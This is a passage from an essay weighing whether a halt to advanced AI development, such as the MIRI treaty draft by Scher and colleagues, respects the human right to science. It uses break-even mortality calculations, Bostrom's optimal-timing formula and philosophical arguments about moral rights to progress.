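- They would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, research into training AI outside monitored facilities, and the development of better AI chips. For the part of this research that the treaty's technical body prohibited outright, states could not fund, teach or publish it.
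- Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain free. The technical body could also authorise runs above the limit for medical technology.
- The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades.

The limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. However, existing models would remain in use, and the exemptions for medicine address much of the concern about applications critical to health. A treaty that nearly every country joined would also avoid the main weakness of a national cap, which is that developers can move to another country.

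The requirement that limits be set by law is harder to meet. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds or the boundaries of forbidden research with immediate effect for 30 days. A project that was lawful when a scientist began it could break the rules a week later. To satisfy article 4, each country's legislation would have to require that such changes be published before they are enforced and allow researchers to appeal.

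The restrictions on research need the strongest justification, because they limit its content. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but defend them with an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would need no approval under the treaty, could produce what takes 10<sup>24</sup> today. Some advances are also sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

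This is a good reason to restrict research during a halt that lasts decades, because improving methods would make a cap on computing power useless by itself. The case is weak for a two-year halt, since methods would improve about ninefold and states could respond by lowering the threshold. The longer states intend to stop, the more research they have to suppress, so a very long halt is hard to justify both for its length and for the additional research it restricts.

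Some of the individual restrictions are also easier to justify than others. A ban on methods for training AI in secret protects the treaty's enforcement and leaves most of computer science unrestricted. A ban on research into more efficient chips is harder to justify, because that research could save electricity in every data centre, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the most relevant hardware companies employ around a million people. A ban on teaching is probably the hardest to defend. Their draft also contains a milder category, "controlled" research, which can continue if the authorities monitor it. A state with a strict burden of justification should use that category wherever it can, and prohibit work only when the result itself would be dangerous to know.

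Scher and colleagues leave open the details of how the halt would end, but suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the aims its designers intend) and an established consensus about the methods. Scientists might meet these conditions, though probably not soon. China and the United States would each have a veto over the technical body, so either could refuse to relax the thresholds. Scher and colleagues would rather plan for a long halt that leaders can cut short than a short one that may prove inadequate. The Covenant supports planning for a short halt instead, because the state has to justify a restriction for as long as it continues. Bostrom suggests a more limited pact, in which the two countries suspend large training runs for a finite period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

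Countries that stayed out of the agreement would fare worst. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips, and Scher and colleagues mention that members could also cut off their remote access to chips and AI models. Cutting off that access would take existing benefits from people because of their government's decision. A party to the Covenant could hardly defend this unless those people's use of the models was itself dangerous.

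The cap and the medical exemptions could satisfy article 4 if the evidence of danger is good enough. The indefinite duration and the wider bans on research would probably need much more evidence than anyone has now.

### Withdrawing systems already in use

Withdrawal does the most definite harm, and the people it affects have the strongest complaint. A blind person who uses a chatbot to read letters aloud would lose that help on the day of the order. Article 4 and the presumption against retrogressive measures would both apply, and the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expects states that take such measures to mitigate the inequalities that can grow in times of crisis. A government should therefore give notice where it can and help people who depend on the system find a substitute.

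A government may have its best evidence when it withdraws a system already in use, because it can point to what the system has done. It can also choose a narrower remedy, such as ordering the company to disable one function or restrict who may use the system. A complete withdrawal is justified if the danger is serious and narrower steps would not remove it. If the company then fixes the fault, the withdrawal is no longer justified and the system should return, as ChatGPT did in Italy.

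Some systems cannot be withdrawn. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that took more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. Developers have published the weights of many of these, and Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using them. They would ban only large amounts of further training. An order to stop using such a model would fail the article 4 test because it would burden people who obey the law and do little about anyone else. By contrast, a developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers.

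A halt meant for future systems can also withdraw services that people already use. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to power them off, and any service that depended on them would stop. A state that adopted this rule would need a plan for hospitals and other essential users before inspections began.

### A break-even calculation

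Proportionality requires comparing what people lose through delay with what they gain in safety. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how the comparison works, not forecasts.

If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a one-year halt delays this benefit by exactly one year, the halt allows 10 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With 8.2 billion people alive, the halt prevents as many expected deaths as it allows if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by 10 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.12 percentage points. A five-year halt allows 50 million deaths and has to lower the chance by about 0.61 points to offset them.

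Both inputs are open to dispute. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, or about 62 million a year, which is the most AI could prevent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The last two columns of the table show how much of the total risk a one-year delay would have to remove, first if that risk is 1 per cent and then if it is 10 per cent.

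| Deaths prevented per year (assumed) | Break-even for one year (points) | Break-even for five years (points) | Share of a 1% risk to remove in one year | Share of a 10% risk to remove in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.012 | 0.061 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 10 million | 0.12 | 0.61 | 12% | 1.2% |
| 62 million | 0.76 | 3.8 | 76% | 7.6% |

If the risk is 10 per cent, a one-year delay has to remove only a fairly small part of it to do more good than harm, even in the bottom row. If the risk is 1 per cent and AI would end all death, a five-year halt would do more harm than good even if it removed the whole risk.

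Bostrom counts years of life rather than deaths, which makes delay look worse. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could raise this to 1,400. If the only choice is between launching the superintelligence immediately and never launching it, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk that everyone dies is below 97 per cent. If one accepts his assumptions about medicine, this counts against a permanent ban, but the calculation doesn't cover a temporary one. The 97 per cent threshold also depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33 per cent if success added only 20 years to people's lives.

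For temporary delays, Bostrom derives the best time to wait:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe from launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is *m*<sub>0</sub> without superintelligence (1 in 40) and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful launch (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, there is no reason to wait. With a risk of 20 per cent that falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about 3.2 years. With a risk of 10 per cent, the best delay is about five weeks if the risk falls at the same rate and about 19 months if it halves each year.

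One of these inputs, a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At that rate, about 205 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive would die in the first year, more than three times the 62 million who actually die. Bostrom chose the rate because it gives an average of 40 remaining years of life, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. On his figures, a 10 per cent risk has to fall by about 20 per cent a year before waiting is worthwhile, but with the actual death rate it has to fall by only about 6 per cent a year.

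Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly to AGI and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. This supports a short halt near the point of danger much better than a long one that starts now. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody can tell where that point is.

In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says his analysis does not imply any particular policy. A commenter on the forum LessWrong still predicted that people would quote the result as support for acceleration, even though the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the analysis may be one component of a more complex view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

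### What the sum leaves out

The benefits are uncertain. If there is only a 50% chance that AI would prevent the assumed 10 million deaths, the expected number of deaths from delay halves, and so does the break-even point. The benefits may also arrive slowly. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. If specialised tools that a halt still allows could prevent some of the deaths, those deaths should not be counted against the halt.

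The risk reduction is uncertain too, and a halt could increase the risk. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to less careful developers, or better chips and methods might accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. If a halt makes catastrophe more likely, it does more harm than good, however few people die because of the delay. Time alone will not make AI safer, so a state needs to explain what would do so during the halt.

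The sum also doesn't show who receives the benefits. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. This is a serious argument under the right to science, which requires states to give special attention to disadvantaged groups. But it depends on those people getting the new treatments. If the rich got them first, a poor patient would face the same risk from an early launch as everyone else and perhaps receive hardly any of the benefit.

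Future people are missing as well, because Bostrom considers only those alive now. He notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. The main drawback of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder took that approach in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could still be a rational gamble. So including future people generally favours patience, but it does not justify waiting for perfect safety.

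Finally, many people deny that adding up lives can settle a question about rights. At a risk just under Bostrom's 97 per cent limit, a launch would probably kill everyone, yet it would raise average life expectancy because people would live so long in the few outcomes where they survived. Someone could consistently accept this arithmetic and still refuse the gamble. Under article 4, such a calculation can show that a halt is grossly disproportionate or that its harms are modest, but it cannot by itself show that the state has treated each person's rights properly.

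### Features of a defensible halt

A government that wanted its halt to survive a challenge under the right to science could do several things.

- It could act through a published statute with a clear threshold, and allow developers and researchers to appeal to a court.
- It could set an end date, perhaps after a year or two, and require new evidence for each renewal. Supporters of the halt would then have to keep making their case.
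- It could publish conditions for resuming work that a developer could realistically meet, and have someone other than the developer check them.
- It could exempt specialised AI for medicine and other basic needs, and allow larger training runs for those purposes under supervision.
- It could leave existing systems in use unless a particular one proved dangerous, and help poorer countries to get access to them.
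- It could limit computing power first, and restrict research only where the cap would otherwise fail. Monitoring should come before prohibition, and licensed researchers should still be able to study large models.
- It could pay for safety research during the halt, because the case for delay depends on the risk actually falling.
- It could seek an international agreement from the start, so that the halt would protect people and not just move the work abroad.

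Some of these features would make a halt less effective. With an end date, developers would know when to have their chips ready. A company might describe a general-purpose model as a medical one to get an exemption. If research continues freely under a cap, AI may advance abruptly when the cap ends. Article 4 does not require a state to choose a milder design that would defeat the purpose of the halt, but the state must be able to explain why each feature it rejects would defeat that purpose.

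## Whether there is a moral right to scientific progress

A halt designed along these lines might well satisfy the Covenant. But the Covenant does not bind the United States or any company, so a human rights objection to an American ban or a developer's own pause would have to rest on a moral right that exists without a treaty. That right would also have to cover technology nobody has built yet, which is harder to establish.

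### Moral and legal human rights

In *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse* (2017), the philosopher Allen Buchanan defines moral human rights as the rights all people have because they are human. Legal human rights are those in international human rights law. The right not to be tortured is both, because torture would wrong its victim even if no state had ever signed a treaty against it. The right to paid holidays is in article 7 of the Covenant, but it is doubtful that a medieval farmer who never had a paid holiday suffered a violation of his human rights.

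Buchanan uses the term "Mirroring View" for the assumption that a legal human right is justified only if it matches a moral human right, spells one out in more detail, or helps to realise one. Besson, in *International Human Rights Law and Mirrors*, sums up this view as the idea that legal human rights are moral ones "in legal dress".

Buchanan thinks the Mirroring View is false. A review of his book *The Heart of Human Rights* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains his reasoning with the example of health. A moral right has to rest on something about the person who holds it, such as an interest weighty enough to put other people under a duty. The legal right to health requires a state to build hospitals and train doctors. No single person's health could justify all that, and it is justified partly by the interests of everyone else who will use the hospitals. States can therefore have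 good moral reasons to create a legal right even if no individual already had a matching moral right.

The right to science seems to fit Buchanan's account well. No one could demand spending billions on universities and laboratories for the sake of their own cure, but millions of people benefit from these institutions. If Buchanan is right, opponents of a halt cannot treat article 15 as proof of a moral right to progress, but doubt about whether that moral right exists is not enough reason for supporters of a halt to dismiss the article.

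The reviewer is not persuaded by Buchanan. Courts such as the European Court of Human Rights impose fairly narrow duties that closely follow moral rights, and the extensive duties Buchanan has in mind come mostly from UN committees that cannot bind states. The reviewer would trace a state's duties on health and education to each person's moral right to be treated as an equal. Applied to science, that right would require a government to give everyone's interests equal weight when deciding whether to halt AI, but it would not require any particular amount of science.

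The review also uses a point from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A duty to achieve some end does not make every means to that end a duty, because there are usually several. A state that owes its people better health does not therefore owe them AI research, since it might meet the duty with vaccines, clean water or more nurses.

Buchanan observes that critics often hold states to account under human rights treaties that those states have never ratified, which works because people regard the treaties as morally authoritative. Americans who oppose a halt could therefore cite article 15 against a ban by Congress and expect some people to take them seriously. This would put political pressure on Congress, but it would not show that anyone has a moral right to what the ban prevents.

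### The claim to benefit from advanced technology

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, by Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, makes the most direct argument for a moral claim to technology. It argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it. The paper opens with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but kept them secret for more than three generations to protect the family business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design royalty-free.

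Their first argument relies on a deliberately short list of human rights, which covers basic needs such as food, health, shelter and education. If people cannot meet these needs, others have a duty to help them. When a technology is the only way to help, as a drug may be during an epidemic, the people who need it have a claim to the technology itself. That claim is usually urgent enough to override the owner's exclusive control.

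Gabriel and Kasirzadeh then loosen this condition. They think it can be enough for a technology to be particularly important for meeting a right, even if it is not strictly necessary. Foreign aid often comes with conditions that distort it, and reforming institutions can take decades, so technology may be the best feasible option. Their example is mobile phones in poor countries, where access to them has helped people earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies, without many of the obstacles that slow other kinds of help.

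They accept that AI, in many of its standard uses, may not yet be necessary for meeting anyone's human rights, although it might be for forecasting extreme weather or coordinating help during a disaster. This could change if AI becomes as pervasive as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Their human rights argument also stops applying once people's underlying needs are met. Someone with enough food, decent schooling and good medical care would have no human rights claim to a better chatbot.

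The looser condition helps an opponent of a halt more than the strict one does, because almost nobody can show that a future AI system is the *only* way to meet a need. But whether a system is the best feasible option depends on its drawbacks as well as its advantages, and any risk that it might kill the people it is supposed to help counts against it.

The argument from human rights stops at basic needs, and four other arguments are meant to go further. The argument from beneficence is that developers who can do enormous good with comparatively little sacrifice ought to do it. The argument from circumstances of birth is that where people are born unfairly affects their lives, and sharing technology would make the world fairer. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa, for example, is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a rich country. A third argument is that inventors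 owe something in return for the knowledge humanity has built up over millennia and the work of today's teachers, miners and taxpayers, since they draw on both. The fourth is that people cannot escape the rules of the global economy, which often treat poor countries unjustly, and that those who control powerful technologies share a responsibility to put this right.

### From sharing a technology to continuing to develop it

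The Chamberlens wronged people by hiding forceps they already had. Suppose instead that they had abandoned an early design because they feared it would crush babies' skulls. Women in labour would still have gone without forceps, but they would have had much less to complain about.

Women who needed forceps before anyone had invented them might still have had some complaint. A woman who will die without forceps needs them just as badly whether or not they have been invented. If her claim comes from her need, it seems arbitrary for it to begin only on the day of the invention. This is the best argument for extending a right to share what exists into a right that others not stop developing what doesn't exist yet.

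This argument does not fully extend to AI, however. Before forceps are invented, nobody can give them to her, so she can claim at most a reasonable effort to find something that would help. Raz's point about means then applies. Others can make that effort in several ways, and they may reject one because it is too dangerous. A government that halted advanced AI but generously funded other malaria research could honestly tell malaria patients that it was still making the effort, unless AI had been the only promising line of research.

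The arguments from fairness support an opponent of a halt even less, because they compare what different people have. A halt that keeps new systems from everyone does not give one person an advantage over another. It might preserve existing inequality that AI could have reduced, but AI could also have increased it. The argument from shared knowledge does concern the future, since each generation inherits science partly on the understanding that it will add to it. Yet a generation can do that without adding to every branch, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh themselves accept that some knowledge with dangerous uses may have to stay restricted.

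Of the arguments for a moral right to scientific progress, the argument from beneficence most strongly supports the objection to halting AI. If advanced AI would do enormous good, preventing it would waste that good just as hoarding it would. But an argument that counts all the good a technology might do also has to count the harm. A more modest version, which most people could accept, requires people to do good only when the burden is small. A serious chance of catastrophe is not a small burden, even if most of it falls on people other than the developer. Beneficence also gives people a reason to do good, which is different from a right that somebody holds.

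Gabriel and Kasirzadeh further limit their argument by defining "advanced technologies" as only those that can be expected to create enormous value. They say that their claim may not apply to advanced AI if it fails to meet this standard. They treat measures to control risk as a separate matter, and probably an important one. Anyone who cites their conclusion against a halt is therefore assuming that AI is beneficial enough to continue, which is what the two sides disagree about.

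### Science as something people share by taking part

A right to progress might instead rest on people's interest in doing science. Besson's article *The ‘Human Right to Science’ qua right to participate in science* (2023) considers whether the right protects taking part in science or only enjoying its results, and she prefers the first reading. In *Anticipation under the human right to science* she describes science as a participatory good, which people share by joining in, as they do a conversation, rather than by each taking a portion. She thinks the right was understood this way in 1948, and that the Covenant later reduced it to a passive right to receive benefits.

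Besson writes mainly about law. Wolff (2026), in *What could a human right to participate in science be?*, asks whether there should also be a moral right to participate in science. He argues that people whom others shut out of science lose a way to flourish, a chance to contribute to other people's lives, and a chance to amaze others with their discoveries. He has in mind women, minorities and Indigenous experts whose knowledge scientists ignore. He responds to the objection that not everyone is able to do science by suggesting that the right could belong to people with the ability and motivation. He leaves open whether it is a special right or just part of a general right to opportunities in activities that people value.

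This ground does provide a reason not to stop. If the activity itself is what matters, ending it destroys something valuable even if everyone keeps the existing results. Besson calls science "a never-ending cultural process of creation", and a government that froze research at its present level would end that process. This ground also explains, more easily than the needs of patients could, why it would be wrong to close down astronomy.

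A halt to advanced AI would leave most of the scientific process untouched, though. Some researchers would have a real complaint, because they would lose work they love. But they could still study existing models or move to another field, options that Wolff's excluded scientists usually lack. Their interest in contributing to others' lives also counts against a halt only if their work does contribute. Stopping a chemist from making a new nerve agent, for example, does not deprive him of a chance to help humanity, even if he wants it to help.

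Most people have no part in frontier AI research. A few companies decide what to train and keep much of their work secret, and Besson worries that such private science is less transparent and predictable to the public. If people got a say in whether the largest training runs go ahead, they might participate more in directing science during a halt than before it.

Bidault, in *Considering the Right to Enjoy the Benefits of Scientific Progress*, also warns that a right of access alone treats people as consumers. She gives the example of farmers, who do a kind of science when they observe their land, test what works and improve on it. She quotes Farida Shaheed on the ability to "aspire", meaning to conceive of a better future that one could actually reach. In Shaheed's view, new knowledge widens what people can hope for, and access to a particular technology may sometimes be pivotal. A halt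 could disappoint people who had placed their hopes in AI, but a right to form hopes, and to get the knowledge that helps in forming them, is much weaker than a right to have other people fulfil them.

Combining the arguments from participation and from needs does not make a stronger argument than either one alone. The promise of new medicines is the most appealing reason to continue with AI, but Besson objects to treating science as a source of end-products. Someone who uses her account to defend AI research for its own sake cannot also use it to explain why the medicines give this research priority over other kinds.

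### Who owes what to whom

The philosopher Onora O'Neill raises a more basic problem, known as the claimability objection. She argues that a right exists only if we can say who owes what to whom. The right not to be assaulted meets this condition because everyone has a duty not to assault anyone. A right to food is harder to defend, because until some institution assigns the duty to provide food, a hungry person cannot identify anyone in particular who has violated the right. A right to future cures seems harder still to defend, since it is unclear who should discover them and how hard they should try.

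The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen responds to critics of this kind in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004), where he names O'Neill among those who reject economic and social rights and argues that such rights are human rights. He regards human rights as "primarily ethical demands", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Rights as Aspirations*, so they can exist without legislation. In a passage that Bruenig (2013) quotes in *Amartya Sen*, Sen explains that to assert a human right is to say that some freedom is important and that "we must seriously consider what we should do to help each other realize it".

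Sen accepts that many of the resulting duties are imperfect, meaning that they do not specify exactly what each person must do. In his lecture *Children and Human Rights*, he says that rights give reasons for action to agents who can help. If a child is drowning off a crowded beach, nobody can say in advance which swimmer has the duty to save her, but it would be strange to conclude that she has no claim on any of them.

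This seems a good answer to O'Neill, but it makes the right a weaker objection to a halt. If the duty is to consider seriously how one could help, a government could fulfil it by studying how a halt would harm patients and deciding that the danger from AI was too great. The government would violate the duty only if it ignored the patients or gave their interests hardly any weight.

An opponent of a halt has a better reply, which is that the complaint is about interference and not about a failure to help. Suppose that one of the swimmers is already on his way to the child and a lifeguard holds him back. It is now obvious whom to blame. In the same way, a patient may be unable to say who owes her a cure, but she knows exactly which government stopped the people who were looking for one. O'Neill's objection has much less force against this complaint. (Whether blocking a benefit in this way counts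 as harming someone is itself disputed.)

The lifeguard may have had a good reason, such as stopping the swimmer from starting a motorboat in a crowd of bathers. The reply shows that whoever imposes a halt must justify it to the people it affects, but it does not settle whether the justification is good enough.

The same distinction helps with companies, where the moral objection was supposed to reach further than the law. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two views of human rights duties. On one view, the duties fall first on states and pass to others who can help only when states fail. On the other, they apply directly to everyone, including companies, but those who owe help have discretion over how to give it. Wolff likewise thinks a right usually creates many different duties for different agents. On any of these views, an AI company could have moral duties towards people in need. But a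 company that pauses its own research is like a swimmer who turns back, not like the lifeguard. It has discretion over how to help, and it could do so by giving clinics cheap access to its existing models. The moral objection therefore applies to companies, but it is weakest there.

### Beneficiaries nobody can name

Nobody can say today whose life a future AI system would save. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights rejected the Italian couple's claim about embryo research for roughly this reason. A moral critic might add that a right has to belong to a particular person, and "whoever would have benefited" does not refer to one.

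This objection would also rule out legitimate complaints. If a town removes the crash barriers from a mountain road to save money, it wrongs the drivers who use the road because each faces a higher risk than before, even though nobody knows which of them will go over the edge. People with an incurable disease, who exist now and know who they are, can make a similar complaint. They don't know whether AI would cure them in time, but a halt reduces whatever chance they have.

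People who are not yet born are a more difficult case. A long halt would change the economy, where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Someone born in 2080 after decades without advanced AI would probably never have existed if development had continued, so she could hardly complain that the halt had made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A halt could still be wrong, because people might have duties to make the future go well. But those duties would not correspond to anyone's right, and the objection to a halt is supposed to be about rights. Supporters of a halt mostly don't face this problem, because they fear for people who are alive now.

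### A right too open-ended to constrain anyone

If a right to scientific progress required as much progress as possible, every government would violate it whenever it built a theatre instead of a laboratory. If it required only some progress, almost no halt would violate it, because science would continue in thousands of other fields. It is hard to find a principled amount in between. Such a right is also about as abstract as a right can be, and *Human Rights, Claimability and the Uses of Abstraction* (2013) argues that abstract rights, rather than welfare rights such as the right to food, are the most natural target of O'Neill's objection.

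Critics have long worried that claims of this sort devalue human rights. Eddy recalls that the philosopher Maurice Cranston thought treating paid holidays as a human right would bring "the whole concept of human rights into disrepute". In *Do we really have a right to science*, Ball asks whether everyone can really have a right to a hugely expensive new drug. A right to a drug that does not exist yet would be even harder to honour. Buchanan, more moderately, argues that some apparent inflation of rights is a useful attempt to make an abstract right specific, but that one cannot assume it always is.

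His point suggests a reply, which is to narrow the right. People might have a right that nobody block promising research on a serious disease without a good reason. This right is definite enough that a government could violate it, for example by banning cancer research to please a religious minority or by suppressing a cheap treatment to protect a company's profits. The delegate who complained in 1952 that powerful interests had suppressed useful inventions had something like this in mind.

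The narrower right is plausible, and probably the most the moral argument can establish. It doesn't require any particular rate of progress. It applies to AI only where AI is a promising way to treat a disease or meet some other serious need, and the words "without a good reason" allow restrictions on safety grounds. Someone who used it to oppose a halt would have to argue about how dangerous the research is, as they would under article 4.

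### The dying patient and the unwilling risk-bearer

A claim to scientific progress is most convincing when somebody's life depends on that progress. Suppose a 45-year-old woman has motor neurone disease, which is gradually paralysing her and which no existing drug can cure. She has about five years to live. Researchers are using increasingly capable AI systems to study the disease, and she has reason to hope they will find a cure in time. Then her government halts the development of advanced AI. She has done nothing to deserve this, and most of the officials who stopped the research will live to see it resume.

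A healthy 25-year-old fisherman who has never used AI gets nothing from the research at present. Nobody asked him whether he wanted companies to build systems that might escape human control, and if the systems do escape, he may die with everyone else. He may benefit one day if the research goes well, but he might reasonably prefer to wait.

The following numbers, which are assumptions, not forecasts, illustrate what each could lose. Suppose that, without a halt, AI is certain to lead to a cure within 20 years and is equally likely to do so at any time in that period. The woman then has a 25 per cent chance of living to receive it. A one-year halt delays the cure by a year and reduces her chance to 20 per cent, and a halt of five years or more reduces it to zero. Suppose also that a one-year halt lowers by one percentage point the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The woman and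 the fisherman both gain that point of safety, although she has fewer years to lose, but she also loses five points from her chance of receiving the cure.

| | One-year halt | Halt of five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's chance of a cure in time (25% without a halt) | 20% | 0% |
| Her loss | 5 points | 25 points |

On these figures, the patient has more at stake in a one-year halt than the fisherman does. Anyone who compares only what each individual stands to lose, without adding up gains and losses across people, would have some reason to side with her. Adding them up favours the halt if enough people share the fisherman's position, as the break-even figures suggested for a risk reduction of that size. Refusing to add them up sounds like a way to protect people from reckless gambles, but it can also favour the patient, which is slightly awkward for supporters of a halt.

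Her chance is probably smaller than the example assumes, because clinical trials take so long. Specialised AI tools might also find the same cure during a halt. If only a fifth of her chance depended on more powerful general systems, a one-year halt would lower her chance by one point, the same amount the fisherman gains. A very long halt would still lower it by five points.

The cause of the danger matters as well as the size of the loss. A disease threatens the woman's life, and she wants other people to be free to rescue her, whereas the fisherman faces a danger that other people would create. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, which is why a patient with failing kidneys has no right to take a stranger's kidney, even if she will die without it. Wolff gives a related example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had a duty not to harm others' health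 and governments sometimes enforced it. On this view, the woman cannot demand that the fisherman risk his life to improve her chances.

The kidney comparison is a little unfair to her, because she is asking the government not to stand in the way of scientists who want to help her, not asking the fisherman to give up something that is certainly his. A US federal appeals court considered a similar request in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), and held by eight votes to two that terminally ill patients had no constitutional right to experimental drugs that had passed only early safety tests. Congress opened a route to such drugs anyway in 2018, though it did not oblige companies to supply them. Many people found the patients' case compelling because those who took the drug would bear most of the risk themselves. AI research may also put the fisherman at risk, and she can't consent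 to that on his behalf.

The fisherman also can't demand that nobody ever expose him to any risk. If everyone had such a veto, no one could drive a car. An ambulance that speeds through a town endangers pedestrians to save a stranger, but few people object, because the danger to each pedestrian is tiny, the driver is trained and must take care, and any of them might need an ambulance one day. If advanced AI met similar conditions, the fisherman would have no good reason to stop it. A one in ten chance of killing everyone is far worse than the danger from an ambulance, while a one in a billion chance might be acceptable. The difficult cases lie in between, and a right to progress doesn't determine which of those risks are acceptable.

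Exposing the fisherman to a small risk is easier to justify if he will get a fair share of the technology's benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the idea, that people exposed to the risks of a technology might have a claim to compensation. Compensation works for moderate harms, such as losing a job to automation, but nobody can compensate the dead, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay it. So a promise to share the benefits does not make a large risk acceptable to him.

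He can demand that developers and governments tell him honestly what the danger is, reduce it as far as they reasonably can, and give people like him a say before they go ahead. If the remaining risk is serious, he can also demand that they stop until it is lower, but not after that, because the woman's claim would then be much stronger than his.

She can demand that the government count her likely death among the harms of its decision and explain to her why it thinks the danger justifies the halt. She can ask for every existing treatment and AI tool that might help her, and for public money to go to safer research on her disease. If a narrower halt would protect the fisherman just as well and let that research continue, she is entitled to the narrower one. She also has a claim against delay in the safety work, because a government that stopped the research and then did little to make it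 safe would use up the time she has left for no benefit.
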